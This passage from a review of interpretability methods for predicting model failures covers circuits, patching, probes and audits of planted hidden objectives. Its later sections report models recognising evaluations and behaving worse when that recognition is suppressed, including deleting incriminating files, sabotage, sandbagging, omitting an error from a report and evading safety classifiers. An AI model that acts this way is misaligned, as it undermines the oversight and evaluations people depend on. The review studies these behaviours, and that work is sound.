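Of the 1,347 features that looked easy to interpret, with automatic descriptions scoring at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 (about 6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new texts they should have responded to. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. To check that the new texts were good examples, people rated 62 that had failed to activate their feature, without knowing where the texts came from. They judged 79 per cent of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate the feature.

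The 6 per cent figure may not hold for whole dictionaries, since the researchers excluded nearly 80 per cent of the features they sampled for being too rare or not responding reliably to shortened texts. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive because a more specific one, such as one for algebra, responds instead.

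Low sensitivity leads to false alarms. Suppose a feature causes an error whenever it is active, but its sensitivity is only 0.2, meaning it activates on about a fifth of the inputs that fit its description. A team writes ten such inputs and expects the model to fail on at least half of them. About two will activate the feature. The chance of five or more errors is about 3 per cent, so the team will almost certainly reject a correct account of what the feature does to the output.

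A description can also be too narrow and omit inputs that activate the feature, which leads to missed failures. Someone who described the detector in InceptionV1 as responding to sharks' teeth would have had no reason to try a baseball. One test is to search, as Ma and colleagues did, for texts that activate "reasoning" features without containing any reasoning. Sensitivity doesn't measure whether a description is too narrow, because all the new texts resemble the known examples.

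Checking for descriptions that are too broad takes almost no extra work. The team records whether the feature is active on each targeted input before scoring the answers. If it is inactive on most of them, the test provides little evidence about what the feature does when it is active. Tian and colleagues also point out that when a description fails to predict a feature's activity, the problem may be with the description or the feature. They avoided this ambiguity by generating new texts from the examples rather than from a description. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

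### Circuits that are not specific to their task

A circuit is useful for prediction only if the model uses it across the inputs the prediction covers. If the prediction is about one task, the circuit should also do something for that task that it doesn't do for every other task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both properties on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in models with two to four billion parameters.

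The researchers used two automatic methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to score how much each part of a model contributes to an answer. For each example, the highest-scoring 10 per cent of parts formed that example's circuit, and the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the circuit for the task. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks, which contain each layer's neurons, and once with individual neurons.

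One study of six tasks tested whether each task's circuit was specific to that task. It ablated the circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on the task, then subtracted the average loss on the same task when the other five tasks' circuits were ablated instead. A difference near zero means that ablating a task's own circuit reduces accuracy on it about as much as ablating another task's circuit does on average.

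| Parts of the model | Method | Share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits made of heads and blocks were stable from one example to the next but barely specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were specific to their task, but their neurons were mostly different for each example. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like the neuron circuits.

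The two methods also produced circuits with different parts. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. By this measure, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

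Suppose a team finds that ablating a block ruins a model's addition, concludes that the block handles carrying, and predicts errors on sums with many carries. If ablating the block also ruins the model's answers to science questions, the block probably does something more general, and carries may cause no special trouble. To check, the team can measure the damage to unrelated tasks, ablate another block, chosen at random, for comparison, and search for the parts that handle carrying with a different method.

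These results count more against automatically generated lists of parts than against detailed accounts of a circuit. Wang and colleagues described what the 26 heads in their GPT-2 circuit do and where their outputs go. Such an account could be correct even if the heads also serve other tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that sharing parts between tasks may help models generalise. But even a well-described head can change its role on unfamiliar inputs, as some did in the bracket experiment.

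### Patches that activate an unused pathway

Researchers use activation patching to test which activations a model uses, but patching only one direction within a set of activations can create an effect that the model doesn't produce by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens.

Suppose a component has two activations, *x* and *y*. The value of *x* depends on the input but affects nothing later in the model. A nonzero *y* would change the answer, but *y* is always 0. The activations are (2, 0) on input A and (0, 0) on input B. The component plays no part in distinguishing the two inputs, so copying both activations from A into B leaves the answer unchanged.

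Now suppose that researchers patch only the diagonal direction **v** = (1, 1)/√2. The patch changes the activations on B to

patched B = B + (A · **v** − B · **v**) **v**

A · **v** is 2/√2 and B · **v** is 0, so the patch adds (2/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). This sets *y* to 1, a value it doesn't have on either input, and changes the answer. The diagonal direction looks important because it combines an activation that varies without affecting the answer with *y*, which affects the answer but never varies.

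Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They used a method that searches for the direction with the strongest effect on the output. In an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit, the method found a direction that seemed to carry the position of the names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites figures from that study, in which patching this direction had an effect of 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole layer had an effect of −8 per cent. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in many other MLP layers.

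An evaluator who trusted the direction might look for inputs where its value is misleading and predict errors on them. If ordinary inputs never activate the pathway, these predictions would be false alarms. Zhengxuan Wu and others dispute that the pathway is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the same facts can also be described as two parts of the layer that both carry the information and normally cancel each other out, but they think it implausible that nearly every such layer contains such a pair. They also used the same search to find a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 that further experiments confirmed, so the method can work.

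The comparison with the whole layer is a good check. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, approximately,

effect of the whole ≈ effect of one part + effect of the rest

provided that the two parts are at right angles. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the other way. They tested this on a film review, using the activations just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Copying all of these activations from a negative review into a positive one changes the answer exactly as much as replacing the review itself. Copying one learned direction changed it three times as much, so the rest must have pushed back by about twice the normal effect. Across six small models, the learned direction had between 2.0 and 4.8 times the normal effect.

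Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the direction to match the normal effect instead of to maximize it. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction. An evaluator should also patch all the activations at the same place, and be suspicious if patching the direction alone has a larger effect.

Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation also relies on directions found by searching for an effect, so it could have the same weakness. But they used those directions to predict which answers were wrong on changed prompts, and most of those predictions were right, which is separate evidence that the directions carried useful information.

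### Backup components

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues switched off the three main name mover heads in GPT-2, other heads made up for most of the loss. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern in a larger model recalling facts, where knocking out one attention layer strengthened the effect of another.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution to the right word's score with the change in that score after ablating the head. If a head directly adds 3 points and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up for 2.5 points. They measured this for the individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text. The model compensated only partly for the loss of many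 heads in later layers, so ablating them still had a small, noticeable effect.

Compensation can cause both missed failures and false alarms. An evaluator who ablates a head on ordinary inputs and sees no change may decide not to test it further. They will then miss a failure if the backup is unreliable on unusual inputs, as Li and colleagues suspected in their bracket models. Another evaluator may see that the head contributes a lot directly and predict errors wherever it malfunctions. This prediction is a false alarm if other components correct the answer.

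The word "backup" may suggest the wrong mechanism. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair comes from components that oppose a head all the time. When researchers weaken the head, the opposition weakens too, so the score falls less than they expect. On the sentences about Mary and John, all seven heads that followed the paper's rule were opposing components of this kind.

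Under either explanation, ablation only partly reproduces a natural failure. An ablated name mover contributes nothing useful, whereas in a natural failure it copies the wrong name. Components that compensate for a missing signal may not correct a false one. An evaluator can expose hidden compensation by measuring the head's direct contribution as well as the total effect, and by ablating the head together with its likely backups. The evaluator has to patch in a false signal to test whether the rest of the model corrects it.

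### Web agents that invent page elements

Current methods may not work for some behaviours. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model had to choose one action from a list of those available on the page. In 32.6 per cent of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a particular car on a dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the list did not include.

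The team could predict and often prevent these errors. A probe at the end of the prompt separated invented actions from valid ones with an AUC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Pushing the activations along a direction taken from another probe, at a slightly later point, corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. If these rates held for all 2,071 steps, the change would fix about 570 errors and cause about 100 new ones.

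The attempts to find the cause were much less successful. When the researchers disturbed single heads and blocks, the model made a different kind of error. Amplifying one block made it write meaningless strings of characters, whereas the elements it normally invented were plausible, such as "Search". The best combination of changes to heads and blocks corrected only 8.9 per cent of the inventions. A ready-made sparse autoencoder did not help, because the features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

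Patching showed that the action list influenced the choice, but not which property of the list mattered. The source of the information also varied between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same element and could copy it from its own history, so corrupting the list made little difference.

A circuit analysis normally compares two inputs that differ in one respect, such as two sentences with the names swapped, but two steps on live websites differ in the page, the task and everything the agent has done so far. The researchers tried to create matching pairs by deleting the action that the model had correctly chosen. The model then invented an action in only 38 per cent of cases, and the two runs soon diverged, so the pairs are a poor basis for patching. Deleting the correct action is more promising as a behavioural test, because it caused failures at steps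 the model had previously got right, but the test would need a control that deletes some other action.

The probe was also sensitive to the prompt's format. When the team presented the action list as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, the probe's accuracy dropped substantially and the correction lost much of its effect. So the direction partly reflected the format and not just the tendency to invent elements. Repeating a test with a harmless change of format is an easy way to expose this problem.

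The study tested only one fairly small model, and a method that failed here could work elsewhere. Still, it shows that researchers can detect and reduce a failure without being able to predict which web pages will cause it. They can check whether an analysis explains the behaviour by intervening on the supposed cause to try to reproduce the natural error. No single component passed that test.

### Weak detectors that may still suggest hypotheses

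Disappointing results have led some researchers to question the practical value of sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported negative results for them on practical tasks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for features that indicate whether Gemma 2 recognises a question as answerable, and found that probes on the model's activations outperformed the features.

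*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Kenny Peng and colleagues, 2025) replies that detection is the wrong use for sparse autoencoders. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. An autoencoder needs no labels and produces thousands of candidate concepts, possibly including some that nobody has considered.

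This reply makes sense for predicting failures. On this evidence, a probe is the better first choice for detecting errors of a known kind. Finding a failure mode that nobody has listed requires a hypothesis, and researchers can form one from a feature even if it is a mediocre detector. For example, from the features for familiar and unfamiliar names, they can hypothesise that a model will tend to invent an answer when it recognises a person's name but cannot recall the fact it was asked for.

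Suggestions from internal findings are easy to produce, but many are wrong. A feature for cryptographic keys suggested an explanation for GPT-2's errors that later tests refuted, and the features in the web-agent study suggested nothing useful. A fair test of whether features help would have one group predict failures from a list of features while another group, given the same amount of time, uses only the training data and the model's outputs. The test would compare how many new failures each group finds, which a detection score doesn't measure.

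### What a failed prediction rules out

A prediction about inputs depends on the hypothesis and on several assumptions around it. If the prediction is wrong, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the result alone does not show which.

Take the attention head that supposedly copies the last date in an email. Suppose the model answers the targeted emails as well as the controls. The head may not copy the last date after all. But it is also possible that it does so only in the kind of email the team analysed, that its output has little influence on the answer, or that another component corrects the mistake. If *h* is the probability of the hypothesis before the test and *a* is the probability that all the assumptions hold, then after a failed prediction the probability of the hypothesis is

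*h*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *h* × *a*)

This supposes that the hypothesis and the assumptions are independent, and that the errors will appear if and only if they all hold.

Suppose the team gives the hypothesis an even chance of being right (*h* = 0.5) and gives each of its four assumptions an 80 per cent chance of being true. Then *a* is 0.8^4, or 0.41, and the failed prediction lowers the probability of the hypothesis only from 0.5 to 0.37. If the team has checked each assumption and is 98 per cent sure of it, *a* is 0.92 and the probability falls to 0.07. The emails and the model's answers are the same in both cases, but the failed prediction is strong evidence against the hypothesis only when the team is nearly sure of its assumptions.

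The team can make some of these checks during the test. If the head attends to the meeting date in the targeted emails, the hypothesis is wrong, at least for emails of this kind. If the head attends to the later date and copies it, but the model still answers correctly, the head behaved as hypothesized and the team should look for whatever corrected the error. Without these measurements, the team could blame an untested assumption after every failed prediction and never learn whether its hypothesis about the head was wrong.

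## Models that may behave differently when tested

Every prediction so far has assumed that a model responds to a test input as it would to the same input in ordinary use. GPT-2 cannot distinguish a researcher's sentence about Mary and John from a customer's, but newer models can often detect that a prompt comes from an evaluation, and they may behave better because of it. If they do, the results will overstate how well they behave in ordinary use, even if the test covers the right situations.

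Suppose a model takes some harmful action in 1 per cent of the relevant situations when it treats them as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *r* of the test items, the evaluator will find

measured failure rate = (1 − *r*) × real failure rate

If the model recognises none of the items as tests, about 300 of them give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it recognises 99 per cent, failures become as rare as the one-in-10,000 trigger discussed earlier, and the evaluator needs about 30,000 items for the same chance. If it recognises all of them, no number of items will reveal a failure. Adding items of the same kind only makes the estimate of the model's behaviour in tests more precise.

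Tests can also miss a problem when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Training may have given the model an objective, meaning a tendency to pursue some outcome across many situations, that ordinary test questions don't elicit. The evaluator then sees good answers, or a few odd ones that seem unrelated.

In a model that recognises tests, some direction in its activations might signal that a prompt is a test and inhibit the harmful behaviour. If so, the behaviour should become more common when this signal is absent or when researchers suppress it. An equally large change along an unrelated direction should not have this effect.

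### An audit for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a language model and had four teams look for it. Chat models often learn from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, so it had learned to seek high scores from the reward model in general, not just to exploit particular errors.

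The teams did not know the objective or how the researchers had planted it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data.

This shows that more access helped, but not how much of the help came from the model's internals. Every team that could look inside the model could also search the data, which contained the documents about reward models. Outside evaluators usually have access to neither the internals nor the data.

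### Internal tools compared with better prompting

One model and four teams are too few to compare methods, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to some country. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model then received one of two kinds of training not to admit the behaviour. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, a lenient standard but the same for every tool.

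With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and gave the investigator all the responses. They raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent without access to activations.

The internal tools had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and pushing the activations towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

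The investigator was part of the problem, because it sometimes ignored useful evidence or drew no conclusions from it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that revealed the behaviour when tested separately did not always help in a full investigation. The choice of inputs may also have mattered. Several internal tools, including the sparse autoencoders, used the model's activations on 50 generic prompts, which may contain no trace of a behaviour that appears only in special contexts.

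Internal tools can also seem more useful than they are, because an auditor who discovers a hidden rule using a model's activations might also have discovered it by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small models, each trained to follow a hidden decision rule, such as breaking a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third learned no explanation.

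The auditor, again a language model, saw ten inputs with the model's answers and had to predict its answers to 90 others. When the model explained its answers honestly, asking it for explanations helped the auditor at least as much as any internal tool. When the explanations were false or missing, methods based on the gradient for each part of the input improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts were in the input, while the gradients reflected which ones decided the answer.

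Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what an internal tool can add. Let *Y* be the model's answer to a new input *X*, *D* the answers the auditor has already seen, *V* the model's explanation and *W* the tool's output. For the best possible use of this evidence,

gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ × *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) )

where *I* is the amount of information that the tool gives about the answer beyond everything else the auditor has. If an honest explanation already settles the answer, *I* is zero and so is the gain, however accurately the tool reads the activations.

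*How to train your model organism* (2026) supports the same point. In its audit of models with planted biases, prompting worked best on the models that mentioned their bias most often (correlation 0.79). Internal tools are therefore most useful when a model doesn't describe its own behaviour, and even then the measured gains are small so far.

### Looking for a sign of being tested

Behaviour that changes under testing is harder to audit than most of these planted behaviours, because the model may recognise the auditor's questions as a test and behave well. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested also affects its response, because the question suggests the answer. A probe avoids this problem by reading the model's activations directly.

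Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Like the refusal direction, the probe's direction is a difference between average activations, in this case between testing and deployment contexts. On a dataset of prompts from both contexts, their chosen probe reached an AUC-ROC of 0.816, while random directions scored 0.517. Prompt length scored 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598, so the probe detected more than these surface cues.

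The researchers then applied the probe to four sets of prompts designed to study deception. It classified 37, 81, 94 and 100 per cent of the prompts in these sets as tests. These figures suggest that the model represents many safety tests as artificial, but the probe may partly respond to exam-like style. Prompts that it classified as tests tended to have more structure and formatting, and it also gave test-like readings for real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark items.

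To find out whether the sign affects behaviour, researchers use steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + α × **v**

If **v** points from "real use" towards "test", a negative α suppresses the sign of being tested and a positive α strengthens it.

Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with the probes restored less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, and the best sparse autoencoder feature restored about 25 per cent. Adding a suffix about deployment to the prompt restored 83 per cent. A feature for Japanese emoticons, included as an irrelevant control, restored 21.8 per cent, so the best feature's result is weak evidence that its meaning mattered.

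Later work on open models found clearer causal effects, though not all of them fit the usual worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports probes with an AUC-ROC of up to 0.86, and in nearly every model the probes revealed more than the model's own answers did. Steering an eight-billion-parameter model changed its rate of compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points on 200 prompts, while steering along random directions had no effect. However, steering towards "deployment" made the model safer and steering towards "evaluation" made it less safe, the reverse of the expected pattern.

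A model's tendency to mention a test is also separate from the internal sign. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered Olmo3 and Qwen3 models towards the evaluation side, which made them mention being tested more often. The size of the effect depended on the model, and strong enough steering produced empty or meaningless text.

### Suppressing the sign in Claude models

The most detailed suppression results are in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, one of the long testing reports that Anthropic publishes with each new Claude model. The main test used 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong and get away with it. In one, Claude works for a company that has been sharing confidential techniques with students, and it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window. The researchers counted misaligned actions,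 meaning actions that go against how the developer intended the model to behave.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios, but in more than 80 of them it wrote that it might be in a test. The researchers suppressed several directions related to testing. Some were sparse autoencoder features, and others were differences between the activations for paired sentences, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one.

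| Test | Mentioned a test, unedited | Misaligned, unedited | Misaligned, sign suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The figure of 8 to 9 per cent comes from the most effective direction. Most of the others gave 1 to 5 per cent or had no effect, and the lowest of these rates reflect a change in only one scenario. Suppressing ten random features of the same size produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the most effective directions did more than disturb the model.

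The predicted effect appeared, but only in some tests and at modest rates. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising evaluations. It also pointed out that the edited model still misbehaved less often than its predecessor, the unedited Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the edits and in some cases did worse than Sonnet 4.

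In the example with the company files, the unedited model refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. With one direction suppressed, it deleted them. The internal sign of being tested may therefore affect behaviour without appearing in the text, so counting mentions of testing could underestimate its influence.

The researchers also looked for the effect without editing the model. They collected ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier version, because the final version mentioned tests too often for a useful comparison. Among responses that didn't mention tests, the features related to testing distinguished good from bad behaviour slightly better than chance. The relationship was even weaker when the researchers used activations from the prompts alone. This analysis is closer to a prediction about natural behaviour than the edits are, and it suggests that the features explain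 only a small part of the differences between responses. The relationship could also exist because scenarios that look fake happen to be less tempting.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic suppressed similar directions while an automated auditor led the model through long conversations. Suppressing one direction, the difference between "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and merely having one, moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. With this direction suppressed, the model scored worse than the unedited Claude Opus 4.5 but better than the unedited Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the other directions or random ones had much smaller effects.

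Anthropic suppressed three directions in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and again found that the model cooperated more with misuse. Scores for deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. If suppression makes Mythos Preview behave more as it does in deployment, the prediction is that the deployed model will be easier to misuse than the tests suggest, but not much more deceptive.

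Cards for other models show that models still often recognise tests, but the trend isn't steady. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 card in which Anthropic withholds the full results of three scenarios because the model often recognised them as tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. The card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5 also describes significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, mentions tests less often than the models Anthropic compared it with, and its *System Card* (2026) gives no clear reason. The card's section on the model's internals describes what researchers read from the activations but includes no suppression experiment.

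### What else the edit may change

The simplest rival explanation for these results is that steering damaged the model. In the file-deletion example, Claude deleted the files without discussing the decision, which Anthropic considers unusual for misaligned behaviour in an unedited model. According to the card, the edit may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or it may simply have made the model reason worse. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the company chose roughly the strongest edit that rarely produced broken text, but an edit can impair a model's reasoning while leaving its writing fluent.

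Testing random directions helps to rule out general damage, provided there are enough of them. With ten random directions, a direction that has no special effect has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9 per cent) of outperforming all ten random ones. This is more likely to happen by luck when researchers test several directions and report the best one. The Sonnet 4.5 result is stronger evidence than such a ranking, because several directions caused misaligned actions and none of the ten random ones did. The emoticon feature in Llama shows why the comparison matters, since a team that had tested only relevant features would have overestimated how specific those features' effects were.

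For Opus 4.6, Anthropic derived its control directions from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one in which a train arrives and one in which it leaves. It used the same procedure as for the real directions, so the controls resemble those directions more closely than arbitrary numbers would. However, the controls cannot show whether a real direction combines recognition of tests with something else relevant to behaviour, such as caution.

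One of the most effective features in Sonnet 4.5 responds to "fake or suspicious content". Suppressing it could make the model less suspicious in general, and so easier to misuse in real conversations as well as in tests. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility for Opus 4.6, which may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same in deployment, and its behaviour in the unedited tests would be the better guide to its behaviour there. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this explanation should not be very difficult to test.

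A matched control would apply the same edit to inputs where the sign of being tested is already absent, such as real conversations in which a probe doesn't detect it. If the edit removes only the model's recognition that it is being tested, the model's behavior should change little on these inputs. If the model becomes more careless or compliant on them too, the edit has removed something else.

Suppression may also be incomplete, so a finding of no misaligned actions is hard to interpret. According to thezvi, the edits to Opus 4.6 made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on whether it recognised them without saying so. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in the financial-crimes test even when the internal sign of test recognition was suppressed. Its good conduct there may not have depended on recognising a test, or it may still have recognised one through another representation.

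Measurements of whether a model recognises a test without saying so are uncertain. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a probe and an activation verbaliser, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions in plain language. Their results correlated only weakly. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness in that model. It also warns that the evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

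### Predicting behaviour in deployment

Evaluators can make the test more realistic instead of editing the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used new methods for this when it tested whether an early version of Claude Opus 5 would undermine safety research while working as a research assistant. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8 per cent of the main runs. When AISI showed it real deployment data beside synthetic copies and asked which was which, it was right 95 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 72 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

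The realistic scenarios kept the model from mentioning tests very often, but when asked, it could still tell the scenarios from deployment. This doesn't show that it makes the distinction unasked or acts on it. In a second test, Opus 5 continued sabotage already under way in only 2 of 1,482 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate is probably below 0.5 per cent, but only for situations that the model treats like this test. In the findings that Anthropic reproduces, AISI says it cannot be confident that good performance on its evaluation represents behaviour in deployment.

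Records of real use can show whether the sign that a model recognises a test is absent outside tests. Anthropic looked for this sign in 465 sessions in which its staff used Mythos Preview for coding, and found it in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 per cent. In the automated audits, 7.6 per cent of turns showed recognition, mostly without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. The sign was therefore much rarer in real work, as the hypothesis requires. But part of the difference may come from the subject matter, because the audits contained many attempts at misuse and high-stakes decisions, while the sessions were mostly ordinary programming. Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in more serious real situations.

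A better comparison would use real attempts at misuse and test versions of the same requests. If the sign is equally active in both, the model's caution should carry over to deployment, and the suppression experiments exaggerate the danger. If it is active only in the tests, the model should refuse fewer of the real requests. Evaluators could check these predictions against the refusals in the same records.

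Internal readings can suggest more specific predictions. Claude Opus 5 was auditing expenses when it noticed that its total would count a receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it said it would note the overlap, but its final report did not mention it. Although nobody had mentioned grading, the descriptions of its activations included "the grader likely won't care". This suggests that the model will leave out such notes less often when the prompt says that someone will check for double counting. Anthropic presents the case as an illustration and does not report testing this prediction. The readings come from an earlier version of the model, and the tool that produces them is a language model that can be wrong.

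The most important prediction is how a model behaves when nobody is watching, which researchers cannot check directly without watching it. They can get around this by training a model to behave differently when tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that did this with several models. Because the researchers know how such a model behaves outside tests, they can check whether suppressing its internal sign that it is being tested reveals that behaviour. Success would make the method more credible, although planted differences, like planted faults in image models, may be easier to detect than natural ones.

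Monitoring after release is the closest substitute for a direct test of natural behaviour. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Opus 5 caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. This figure includes only the cases the monitor recognised. If the monitor catches a share *c* of the real cases and rarely raises a false alarm, the true rate is the reported rate divided by *c*, and developers have to estimate *c* from cases they already know about. Even an imperfect monitor can test whether behaviour after release follows the pattern predicted from the suppression experiments. For Mythos Preview, the predicted pattern is more cooperation with misuse than in the unedited tests, and little change in deception.

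## What behavioural and mechanistic evaluation contribute to each other

To find out whether Claude behaves well only in tests, Anthropic suppressed an internal signal of being tested and then measured how the model behaved in invented scenarios. Answering the question required both the internal change and the behavioural measurement. Researchers still disagree about how much mechanistic evaluation adds in general. Some think that a good enough explanation of a model's computation is itself an evaluation. Others would rather put the effort into better behavioural tests, or think that mechanistic explanations leave out the cases that matter for safety.

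### Explanation as a form of evaluation

Lee and colleagues hold the first view, provided that claims about a model's internals meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a test or an intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis or slightly change the inputs. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do under untested conditions. Falsifiable claims help developers repair known failures, reproducible ones help them detect bad reasoning behind answers that look right, and predictive ones help them anticipate new failures.

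Their translation example shows how an answer that looks right can hide a bias. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence leaves the doctor's gender open and Spanish has to choose one, so the translation is correct and a benchmark would not mark it wrong. The model may still have chosen the masculine because it associates doctors with men. An evaluator with only the outputs would have to compare many translations to find out. If a neuron were known to make the model write "el" in response to the profession, its activity could reveal the bias in a single sentence.

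The imagined training data described earlier cannot show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men, so both interpretations can be reproducible on it. Lee and colleagues argue that only the interpretations' different predictions for new sentences can show which one justifies an intervention. For example, the neuron should be active on a sentence about a male teacher only if it responds to men. If it responds to doctors, removing it might remove the bias, but if it responds to men, removing it could spoil correct translations about men.

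In another version of the example, nobody has thought of gender bias. Researchers notice that the model's representations of profession and gender overlap, and they write test sentences that break the usual pairing of the two. This is the most attractive part of the argument but the least developed. Lee and colleagues name several ways to measure the overlap, such as the angle between two sets of directions, and accept that each would predict different failures, but they don't recommend one.

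They also rate four families of methods against the standards, and none meets all three.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model bases its output on concepts that experts chose in advance. This makes its errors easy to trace, and in one medical example, specialists improved a model's assessments of knee X-rays by correcting its concepts. But the fixed list of concepts makes these models poorly suited to discovering failures that nobody anticipated.

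These ratings are judgements, and some seem too harsh. Li and colleagues used attention patterns to predict which bracket rule a small transformer would follow, and their predictions were usually right. The standards are also better for judging individual claims than whole methods. For example, the claim that an attention head copies the last date in an email is falsifiable whichever tool was used to find it.

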